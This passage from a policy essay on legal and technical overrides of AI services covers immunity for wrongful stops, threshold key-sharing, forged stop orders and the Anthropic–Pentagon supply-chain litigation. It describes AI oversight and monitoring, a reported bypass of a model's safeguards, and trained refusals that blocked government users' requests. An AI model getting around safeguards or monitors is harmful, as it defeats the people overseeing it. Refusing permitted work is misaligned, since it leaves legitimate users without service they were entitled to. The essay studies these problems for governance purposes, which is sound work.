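The main objection to immunity is that it encourages careless stops. Suppose an hour's checking costs a host $1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing that a suspension would be a mistake. If a mistake costs the customer $400,000, the check saves the customer $40,000 on average. If the host would owe only an $82 refund, the check saves the host about $8. The host may still check to keep its customers and reputation, but it already has little legal reason to do so. Full immunity would remove the remaining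 legal reasons, including the risk of a claim from an injured patient.

A narrower immunity could protect an intervener's first decision if the intervener had recorded evidence about the particular customer and chosen a measure no broader than necessary. The protection would end once the customer had supplied credible proof of innocence and the intervener had enough time to check it. In the hospital example, this would cover the suspension at 8 a.m. but probably not the missed dose at noon. The immunity should not cover outsiders who break into other people's computers, because they are the most likely to hit the wrong target.

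A law that shields interveners from large damages could also still give an innocent customer some compensation. When a private party asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction, the court normally requires security to cover the losses of anyone it wrongly restrains. An override law could make interveners pay a fixed sum for each hour of a wrongful stop, whether or not they were careless. The White House programme takes only a small step in this direction. Agencies may require a participating company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract with the government, but the memorandum does not set that money aside for people the company harms.

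## Who holds the power, and how to keep it from being abused or captured

Lawsuits and compensation come after a wrongful stop, when the customer has already lost service. Preventing such stops depends on who can order one and how much that person can do alone. Klaassen and Frazier put "who pulls the trigger" first among the questions that kill-switch proposals leave unclear. In the Brown University report *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) object instead that current proposals dwell on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Both criticisms can be right, because a proposal can name a Cabinet secretary without explaining why that person should decide or how the order would reach a machine.

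The holder of an override power can *abuse* it by using it for something other than preventing harm. Someone else can *capture* it by stealing the credentials, threatening the holder or slowly gaining influence over the institution that holds it.

### Comparing the possible holders

An ideal holder of the override power would act within minutes, know whether the suspicion was true, have no stake in the answer and have to justify the decision afterwards. Nobody meets all four requirements. The ratings in the table are based on judgement rather than measurement.

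| Holder | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Minutes | Best, for its own accounts | Weak, since it has money at stake | Mostly to customers, under terms it wrote |
| Minister | Hours | Second-hand | Weak, since politics may intrude | To voters and the legislature, later to courts |
| Court | Hours at best, often weeks | What the parties present | Strong | Written reasons and appeals |
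| Independent agency | Hours, if someone is on duty | Good, if it has its own experts | Depends on who can dismiss its heads | Reports and court review |
| Affected residents | Days or weeks | Good on the harm, poor on its cause | Strong towards the host, weaker towards neighbours | Public meetings |
| Several bodies jointly | That of the slowest one needed | Pooled | Strong, if they answer to different people | Each can blame the others |

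The host has a large advantage in speed. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert about a misbehaving model is genuine. The host's main weakness is that it may not want to act. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, thinks companies have little incentive to use a switch even if they have one. That is a good reason to doubt that a host would withdraw its best-selling model, but it matters less for individual accounts, since hosts already ban millions of them.

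The order against Fable 5 shows how fast a minister can act. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and within hours the company had withdrawn both models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

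The department's information came from others and was disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The government did not publish its legal basis or a standard outsiders could use to judge who was right. Public fear may also put pressure on ministers to act. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

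A judge has no commercial stake in the outcome and gives reasons for decisions, which can be appealed. American federal rules let judges issue warrants by telephone, so an agency with its evidence ready can get one within hours. But the judge usually hears only one side at that stage and can't inspect the host's logs without help. Colgan and colleagues consider courts the realistic, though slow, route when companies refuse to shut down a rogue system. As they point out, deliberate misuse should be easier for a court in one respect, because the system has an owner whom the court can order to act.

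An independent agency could employ people who can read those logs and keep one on duty at night. The United States has no such body for AI. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) notes that the government's AI testing centre is still part of the Commerce Department. Even a separate agency might not stay independent. Congress allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, but in March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them without claiming cause. An agency can also come to favour the companies it oversees, which hold most of the evidence and may later hire its staff.

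*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for giving power to the people affected. The plan covers automated traffic signals, heating in public buildings and electricity distribution. Any resident could request an override, but residents would not decide whether to grant it. An engineer on duty could stop a system for up to four hours if there was immediate danger. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours, and a civic board with community representatives could impose a hold of up to 30 days.

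The longer stops depend on measured thresholds. One threshold uses the ratio of a system's harm to a particular group, relative to what the group normally uses, to the same measure for everyone else. An override becomes available when the ratio reaches 1.2. In a simulated power shortage, the ordinary controller cut supply to customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as to others. The fallback program reduced the ratio to 0.69 without increasing the total cut. At simulated road junctions, another fallback reduced the typical pedestrian's wait from 90 seconds to 56 and delayed vehicles by six seconds on average.

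These results come from synthetic data and test only the fallback programs. The simulations contained no board, so they can't show whether a real one would decide quickly, wisely or honestly. Mushkani acknowledges that a real scheme would have to guard against "strategic overrides". The plan also deals with city systems that treat people unfairly, and residents are the best witnesses to that treatment. Residents would be much worse at judging whether a particular stranger's account was malicious.

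The time limits would transfer better. The holder who can act fastest can impose only the shortest stop, and anything longer requires a slower, more representative body. Similarly, a host could freeze an account for a few hours on its own evidence, an agency could extend the freeze for a few days, and only a court could extend it beyond that.

### Requiring several keys

Overrides with broad effects justify a stricter rule, such as *threshold authorisation*. Under this rule, an override works only when a set number of separate key-holders approve it, for example three out of five.

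Cryptographers can enforce such a rule mathematically. In a simplified version, the secret signing key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of the five holders receives a different point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two holders can't, because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points. Practical versions use a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key. Some also let three holders sign an order without putting the whole key together, so signing never gives a thief a chance to copy it.

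Suppose an order needs approval from three of five key holders, and each holder has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three fall is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Including the cases in which four or five fall raises it to about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. If each holder is also unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, at least three are unreachable and a genuine order fails about 0.86% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key. The 5% and 10% figures are illustrative.

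| Approvals needed, out of five | Attacker can issue an order | Genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 41% |

If any one of five keys is enough, the system is less secure than with a single key, because an attacker has five chances to get one. Requiring all five is nearly capture-proof but useless in an emergency. Requiring three is a sensible compromise, although the table slightly understates how often it fails. The table counts only absences, but an attacker who controls a holder can also make that holder refuse to sign. Counting both, a genuine order fails about 2.4% of the time.

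When a system requires every key holder to take part, one lost key can block it. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because counting the votes required the keys of all three trustees, and one had lost his. The association lowered the requirement to two keys.

These figures all assume that holders fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that a government puts pressure on all five holders at once and they all give way, the chance of capture rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Adding more holders under the same government would never bring it below 2%. If the government can reach only two of the five, it still needs a third holder, and the chance falls to about 0.4%. Where the holders are based therefore matters more than their number. No government, company or funder should have power over enough holders to reach the threshold.

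American proposals have tended not to address this. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting two other officials. Even if all three had to sign, the same president could dismiss any of them.

Override holders can also all be unavailable for the same reason. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects its most important signing key by requiring at least three of seven volunteers to take part. In February 2020 it had to postpone a signing ceremony because a safe that every volunteer depended on would not open. Similarly, five override holders in one time zone might all be asleep when an emergency happens at 3 a.m.

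Shared evidence is a less obvious reason the holders might all make the same mistake. If all five read the same summary from one agency, a false statement in it can mislead them all, however honest they are. At least one holder should see the original logs, and each should record their reasons separately. Separate records also make it harder for the holders to blame one another later.

### A way in for others

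Many security engineers object to building an override at all, whoever controls it. They argue that other people could exploit the access meant for authorised outsiders. *Keys under doormats* (2015), by Abelson and fourteen other specialists, made this case against encryption that the police can unlock. It concluded that such access would "open doors through which criminals and malicious nation-states can attack" the people the police want to protect (quoted by the Internet Society). A Washington Examiner opinion article by two lawyers and technologists, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), similarly warns that an AI kill switch would bring new dangers to critical infrastructure.

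Supporters of this argument often cite the Clipper chip, the US government's 1993 encryption device. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that such a system begins each encrypted communication with a copy of its key, encrypted so that only the government can read it. The government planned to split each chip's master key between two agencies so that neither could listen alone. This was a threshold rule, but both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

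The chip's best-known flaw let users keep the police out. The field containing the copied key ended in a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to confirm that the field was genuine. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a computer could try random fields until one passed, typically in under an hour. The receiving chip then worked normally, but the field held no usable key. Although the government had kept the cipher secret, Blaze had worked out the checksum's role by experiment, as Metzger (1994) pointed out on a mailing list.

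NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that private use was voluntary. Most people would never have bothered to forge the field, but the people the police most wanted to hear had the strongest reason to do so. A malicious controller has the same incentive to get around an override, and keeping the override's design secret is a poor defence.

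The Athens wiretapping affair is a better example of outsiders gaining access. Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges contained functions for lawful wiretapping, but the company had not bought the software for operating and auditing them. In 2004 intruders secretly installed their own software, which switched the functions on and copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. The tapping went on for months, until an error in the intruders' software disrupted text messages and exposed it. The functions were vulnerable even though Vodafone did not use them, and without the audit software nobody was monitoring them.

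The Salt Typhoon intrusions support the argument less clearly. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. This is good evidence that intruders value what governments collect through special access. But the hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and the public evidence does not show that they got in through the wiretapping systems.

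The closest parallel to an AI override is a small case in Texas. A car dealer in Austin had fitted customers' cars with devices that could block the ignition or sound the horn if a customer missed payments. In 2010 an employee who had lost his job used a colleague's login to trigger the devices in more than 100 cars. Some owners missed work, and others disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. The dealer first suspected mechanical faults. Changing the staff passwords ended the attack, and the police traced it to the former employee through his IP address.

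Abuse of the power to stop a system is usually easier to notice than a secret wiretap, because something stops working. But the harm is immediate, and the victim may mistake the shutdown for a fault, as the Texas dealer did. An attacker could also use an override to prepare for another crime, for example by suspending a hospital's security tools just before breaking into its network.

The objection is stronger the more new access an override creates. Hosts already have tools for closing accounts, and their employees can already misuse them. In November 2017, a departing Twitter worker deactivated President Trump's account, which was restored within eleven minutes. A law that only specifies when a host must use its existing tools adds little danger. A remote link that lets officials operate those tools directly adds much more, and a universal off switch in every chip would be worse still.

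### Why phone locks have caused less trouble

Smartphone theft locks also let someone disable a device from a distance. The American wireless industry first opposed laws requiring them, partly because it feared hackers, and later supported them. In San Francisco, smartphone theft fell by half between 2013 and 2017. Other changes may have contributed, but the locks made stolen phones harder to sell.

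Remote phone locks have been abused. In 2012 hackers talked their way into a technology journalist's Apple account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In 2014 criminals locked some phones in Australia and demanded money to unlock them. Still, the known cases are few compared with the hundreds of millions of phones that have such a lock.

The design explains much of the difference from the Texas cars. A thief who steals one phone owner's password can lock only that owner's phone, whereas a single login at the car dealer reached every customer. The owner of a locked phone can usually unlock it with a password, and has good reason to notice and report a lock imposed by someone else. As a further protection, OnStar's slowdown service requires the police to confirm each stop.

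An override against malicious use can't copy the most important feature of phone locks, because it has to stop the person who controls the system. It can copy the others: separate credentials for each target, easy reversal, and prompt notice to the person affected. This comparison covers too few systems to show how much each feature contributes.

### Political abuse

Governments have long ordered private companies to cut off people's internet access. Egypt's government had internet providers shut down nearly all of the country's access for five days during the protests of January 2011. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments usually cite public safety, but many shutdowns coincide with protests or elections, and some countries have cut access to stop students cheating in exams.

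India's internet shutdowns show how a power can grow beyond its formal limits. In August 2019 the government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir as it revoked the region's autonomy. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. High-speed mobile service did not return to the whole region until February 2021. New rules limited each order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when it runs out, and the committees that review the orders are made up of other officials.

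Outside groups can at least see and count internet shutdowns, because millions of people lose service together. Suspending one political party's AI accounts a week before an election would harm far fewer bystanders, but hardly anyone outside the party would notice. Narrow stops are the best response to misuse but also the easiest to abuse quietly, so they need stricter rules on notice and publication than their small size suggests.

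Suspicion of political motives has already arisen in the United States. Before the Fable order, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably illegal retaliation for protected speech. When the Commerce Department acted in June, the Defense Secretary celebrated. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

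None of this proves that the June order was political, since a company that officials dislike can still pose a real danger. But it shows why a published standard matters, because a court could use one to judge whether the department would have stopped a favoured company's model on the same evidence. Days before the order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for any such power to come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

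### Forged orders

An attacker may not need to capture the holder of an override if they can impersonate the holder well enough to fool the host. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' details to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency requests from real police email accounts they had taken over. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were selling access to such accounts for this purpose.

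The fraud worked because companies expect to answer an emergency request quickly and without a court order. A host that received an emergency stop order would face the same pressure and would also fear a penalty for hesitating. A forger might use a fake order to suspend a competitor, a journalist, or a company that was about to expose the forger. The host could stop most such attempts by calling the agency on a number obtained in advance, which would take a few minutes.

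### Safeguards on the power

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system of human oversight gives attackers a new target, and that they may use bribery, threats and insiders as well as hacking. An override therefore needs protection from the people who run it and their superiors, as well as from outsiders.

*Signed orders* guard against forgery. The host checks each signature against a public key it received beforehand. The order should name the account, measure, start time and expiry time, and carry a unique number so that nobody can reuse it. Changing any detail invalidates the signature. A signature proves only that someone used the right key, so an order for a broad stop should need several signatures.

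*Expiry* means that the host's software restores service when a stop order's time runs out, unless a new order has arrived. India's repeated renewals show that a time limit alone is not enough. A different body should approve each extension, and the paperwork should state how long the stop has lasted in total.

*Narrow scope* should be built into the key as well as required of its holder. A key that suspends accounts should be technically unable to withdraw a model. Limiting how many actions a key can take each day also helps. If the Texas dealer's system had let each login disable only five cars a day, disabling 100 would have taken the former employee 20 days. Hosts sometimes have to close thousands of linked accounts at once, as Anthropic did with the pool it attributed to Alibaba, so additional approvals should be able to lift the limit.

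*Public logs* make hidden abuse harder, but publishing an order immediately could warn a suspect or expose an innocent customer. The authority can avoid this by first publishing only a digital fingerprint of the order, mixed with a random number so nobody can guess the contents. Weeks later it publishes the text, with the customer's name removed if necessary, in a form that anyone can check against the fingerprint. If each entry also includes the fingerprint of the one before, the authority can't delete or backdate an order without leaving fingerprints that no longer match. Outsiders could then count stops, as they count internet shutdowns, and see whether most were used against the government's critics.

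The last safeguard is to *separate detection from authorisation*. Investigators who have spent weeks on a case tend to believe in it, and an informant may have a commercial interest, as Amazon did in Anthropic's success. Suppose investigators wrongly accuse ten customers. A reviewer who examines the original evidence might catch eight of the mistakes and leave two innocent customers suspended, while one who reads only the investigators' summary might catch one and leave nine. The reviewer needs access to the logs, the right to question the investigators and a career that doesn't depend on agreeing with them. A host can reasonably both detect and decide when the action is a freeze of a few hours on one account. Someone other than the accuser should authorise anything longer or broader.

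## What lawful users lose when someone else can stop their system

An override can burden lawful users even if nobody ever uses it against them, because they have to plan for the chance that somebody will. The fullest public argument about this burden is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Department feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do so.

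### Two restrictions and "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Department to do several things that it forbids ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those prohibitions in place, the Department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

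That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the Department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address.

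On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

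Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

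### Three powers a supplier may have

In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them in classified settings, and that it had no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch", Axios reported. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in the California case. Judge Rita Lin wrote in her order that Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or its contractor and cannot afterwards "access, alter, or shut down" it. The model then stays the same. Any improved version is a separate model, which the cloud company and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it.

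Anthropic has much more control over the commercial version of Claude because it runs safeguards that can intervene while a customer is working. People in the dispute often treat three different powers as one.

| Power | How it limits the user | Did Anthropic have it over the Department's Claude? | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual limit | The user promises not to do something, and the supplier can sue or end the contract | Yes, but it could not see a breach | Before signing |
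| Control over future versions | The supplier trains a new version to refuse a task, or stops supplying new versions | Yes, subject to the Department's tests | During testing, or later if the tests miss it |
| Live remote shutdown | The supplier cuts off a running system | No | Possibly only when the system stops |

Only the remote shutdown is plainly an outside override. A controller can break a contractual limit and keep using the system. The Department could have done this because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions. Michael nevertheless described the prohibitions as an "operational veto". His best evidence was a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Waiting for an answer during an attack could be dangerous, but Anthropic could not have stopped Claude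 if the Department had not called.

Control over future versions is harder to classify. A user interrupted by a trained refusal during urgent work may not care that it isn't an override. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or negligent.

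### What the courts decided

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the two designations, but left the Department free to choose another supplier. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. By then the government had largely abandoned the argument that Anthropic had a way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It relied instead on its distrust of the company.

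The law behind this designation addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not contract terms that a supplier states openly. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. Lin answered that many defence suppliers could do the same with an update, and that the Department decided when to deploy each new version. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and not properly considered less intrusive measures.

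Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review Hegseth's other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

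On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.

As reported, the majority did not find that Anthropic had a kill switch. It replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting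 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A model that shut down because of its training would be refusing a task, without anyone at Anthropic sending a command.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

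The courts reached opposite results mainly because the two laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition she had to apply, and neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a model the Department was running. The majority feared Anthropic's control over future versions. That fear is reasonable up to a point, since tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour and may miss a restriction, but it applies to every company that trains a model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing. That description fits Claude's competitors equally well.

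Unlike those competitors, Anthropic had said which uses it would not permit. This gave the Department a concrete reason to expect limits in later versions, but it also let the Department plan for them, which it could not do with a supplier that kept its restrictions secret. If a supplier is excluded because it disclosed its restrictions, other suppliers have a reason to disclose less.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court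 had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

### Two withdrawals by Microsoft

Suppliers of ordinary cloud services often have the power to shut down a system while it is in use, which Anthropic lacked. Microsoft used that power in 2025. That August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it.

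In September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit he did not name in Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records and did not look at the customer's data. An unnamed Israeli official told reporters the decision would not damage the unit's capabilities. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

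The other case concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledges that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

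That wording does not make clear who disconnected Khan. Both versions could be largely true if Khan lost his account while the court as a whole kept its service. Whoever made the decision, the court's staff had reason to think that American sanctions could affect them through an American supplier. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

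Neither case is about a single AI model, and the two stops had different purposes. Microsoft said it was enforcing its own terms in the Israeli case, while the pressure in Khan's case came from a government. A customer therefore has to judge the intentions of its supplier and of any government that can give the supplier orders.

### The cost of depending on someone else

The Department allowed its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, which gives a rough idea of how disruptive an overnight shutdown would have been.

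The government's orders cut some users off from Claude almost overnight. The agency that buys technology for other federal agencies suspended all of Anthropic's models on the day of the President's announcement, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court of "workflows thrown into disarray". More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. For the users who suffered most from a sudden stop in this dispute, the government was a greater threat than Anthropic, although Hegseth had warned that a technology company might hold the armed forces hostage.

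The Fable 5 order in June 2026 had a similar effect on people outside the United States. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, objected in Transformer to a "total lack of rules" about how the government could have such a model turned off. Customers can't prepare properly for a stop if nobody has published the conditions for it. Foreign governments have also noticed the risk. In July, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was reportedly telling American diplomats to play down talk of an "American tech kill switch", according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a day later.

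Customers whose systems are never stopped can still lose money by preparing for a stop. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance every year of a wrongful six-hour suspension that would cost $400,000. Ten of them can expect to be suspended in a typical year, at a total cost of $4 million. If each business instead pays $3,000 a year for a standby service that prevents the loss, the total is $3 million. The host would then record ten wrongful suspensions that appeared to do no harm. The decision rule described earlier would also miss most of this cost, because it counts the losses from a stop but not what everyone else spends to prepare for one. A standby service helps only if the same order does not stop it too.

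### Self-censorship and monitoring

People who think they are being watched may avoid lawful subjects. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, which were legal to read, had fallen after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. The study concerned government surveillance and an encyclopedia, so it doesn't measure how much AI users hold back. But a user who could lose an account as well as privacy has an additional reason to avoid questions that a detector might misread. A novelist can leave out a poisoning scene more easily than a toxicologist can avoid asking about poisons.

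The owner of a model could also use this power to control what people read and write. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that a company whose secret model mediated all information could "censor whatever you please". That would require one company to dominate completely, and a customer who can choose among several suppliers is in a better position. The warning is more persuasive if a government can put pressure on all the suppliers. Henderson made the related point that whichever company replaces Anthropic at the Pentagon will know it may face the same designation if it refuses the Secretary's demands. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI said that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

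To detect misuse directly, a supplier has to monitor lawful users too. In the Department's version of Claude, the software gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene. This made the Department's secrets safer, but Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out if an official had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Microsoft, which says it did not read its customer's files, began its review after journalists published the story. A supplier that promises not to look at what its customers do has to rely on leaks, complaints and billing records to learn of misuse.

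One possible compromise is a monitor that runs inside the customer's own systems and reports only serious alerts to an inspector both sides trust. This would be hard to arrange for a spy agency, because the inspector would need a security clearance and some independence from the agency. A hospital could do it more easily, but the supplier would still have to trust alerts it could not check itself.

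### Moving to systems nobody can stop

A customer who finds these losses too great can move to another host or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The second option may be sensible for a bank with confidential records, since no host can then read its requests or cut it off.

The same move also removes the protection that an override gives to others. If an employee of the bank used the model for fraud, no host would notice. Lawful customers also pay for the development of better private systems, and the companies that install them may not be able to tell a cautious bank from a criminal posing as one. An override that stops many innocent users could therefore prevent less misuse, because those users would create a market for private systems that malicious customers can also use.

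There is little evidence of how often customers leave a host because it could cut them off. The International Criminal Court had an unusually powerful opponent, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to another American host, which could also cut it off. Many customers choose their own hardware for other reasons, such as price or privacy. Still, a host deciding how much evidence to require before a suspension should treat losing customers as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because it can't detect misuse by people who have left.

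### Whether certainty should come first

Supporters of the Department think a military user needs assurance that does not depend on anyone else. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks.

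But a user's wish for certainty is not by itself enough reason to leave other people unprotected. Everyone who depends on a service would like a promise that nobody will interrupt it, and such a promise would have been especially useful to the extortionist who used Claude Code. The people whom a system spies on or attacks never agreed to the contract between supplier and user. If their interests didn't matter, no supplier could cut off a paying customer.

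The Department can object to more than inconvenience, because soldiers could die if a system stopped during an operation. A hospital could say the same about its patients. The risk to lives is a strong reason not to stop a system suddenly, but someone still has to weigh it against the harm the system is doing. The Department can also argue that an elected government, not a company, should make that judgement about military force. This is a good reason to let the Department choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company has never challenged the Department's right to do so. But it doesn't justify requiring every supplier to sell without conditions, or punishing one for refusing.

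Much of the uncertainty comes from customers learning about a limit too late. The Department knew about Anthropic's two prohibitions before it signed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it found them unacceptable. A refusal that nobody had discovered in testing, or a remote shutdown with no warning, would have been far more dangerous. Suppliers can reduce this danger without giving up the ability to stop misuse. They can tell customers what they have trained a model to refuse, promise not to change a version already in use, and publish their grounds for cutting someone off. They should keep the details of their detectors private, since an extortionist who knew exactly what triggered a suspension could stay just below the threshold.

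## Carrying out a stop, reviewing it and restoring service

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government stopping an AI service and later letting it resume. The government feared what users might do with the models and was not pursuing a particular criminal. An authority that ordered a host to cut off a malicious customer would still face many of the same practical problems.

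### From release to withdrawal

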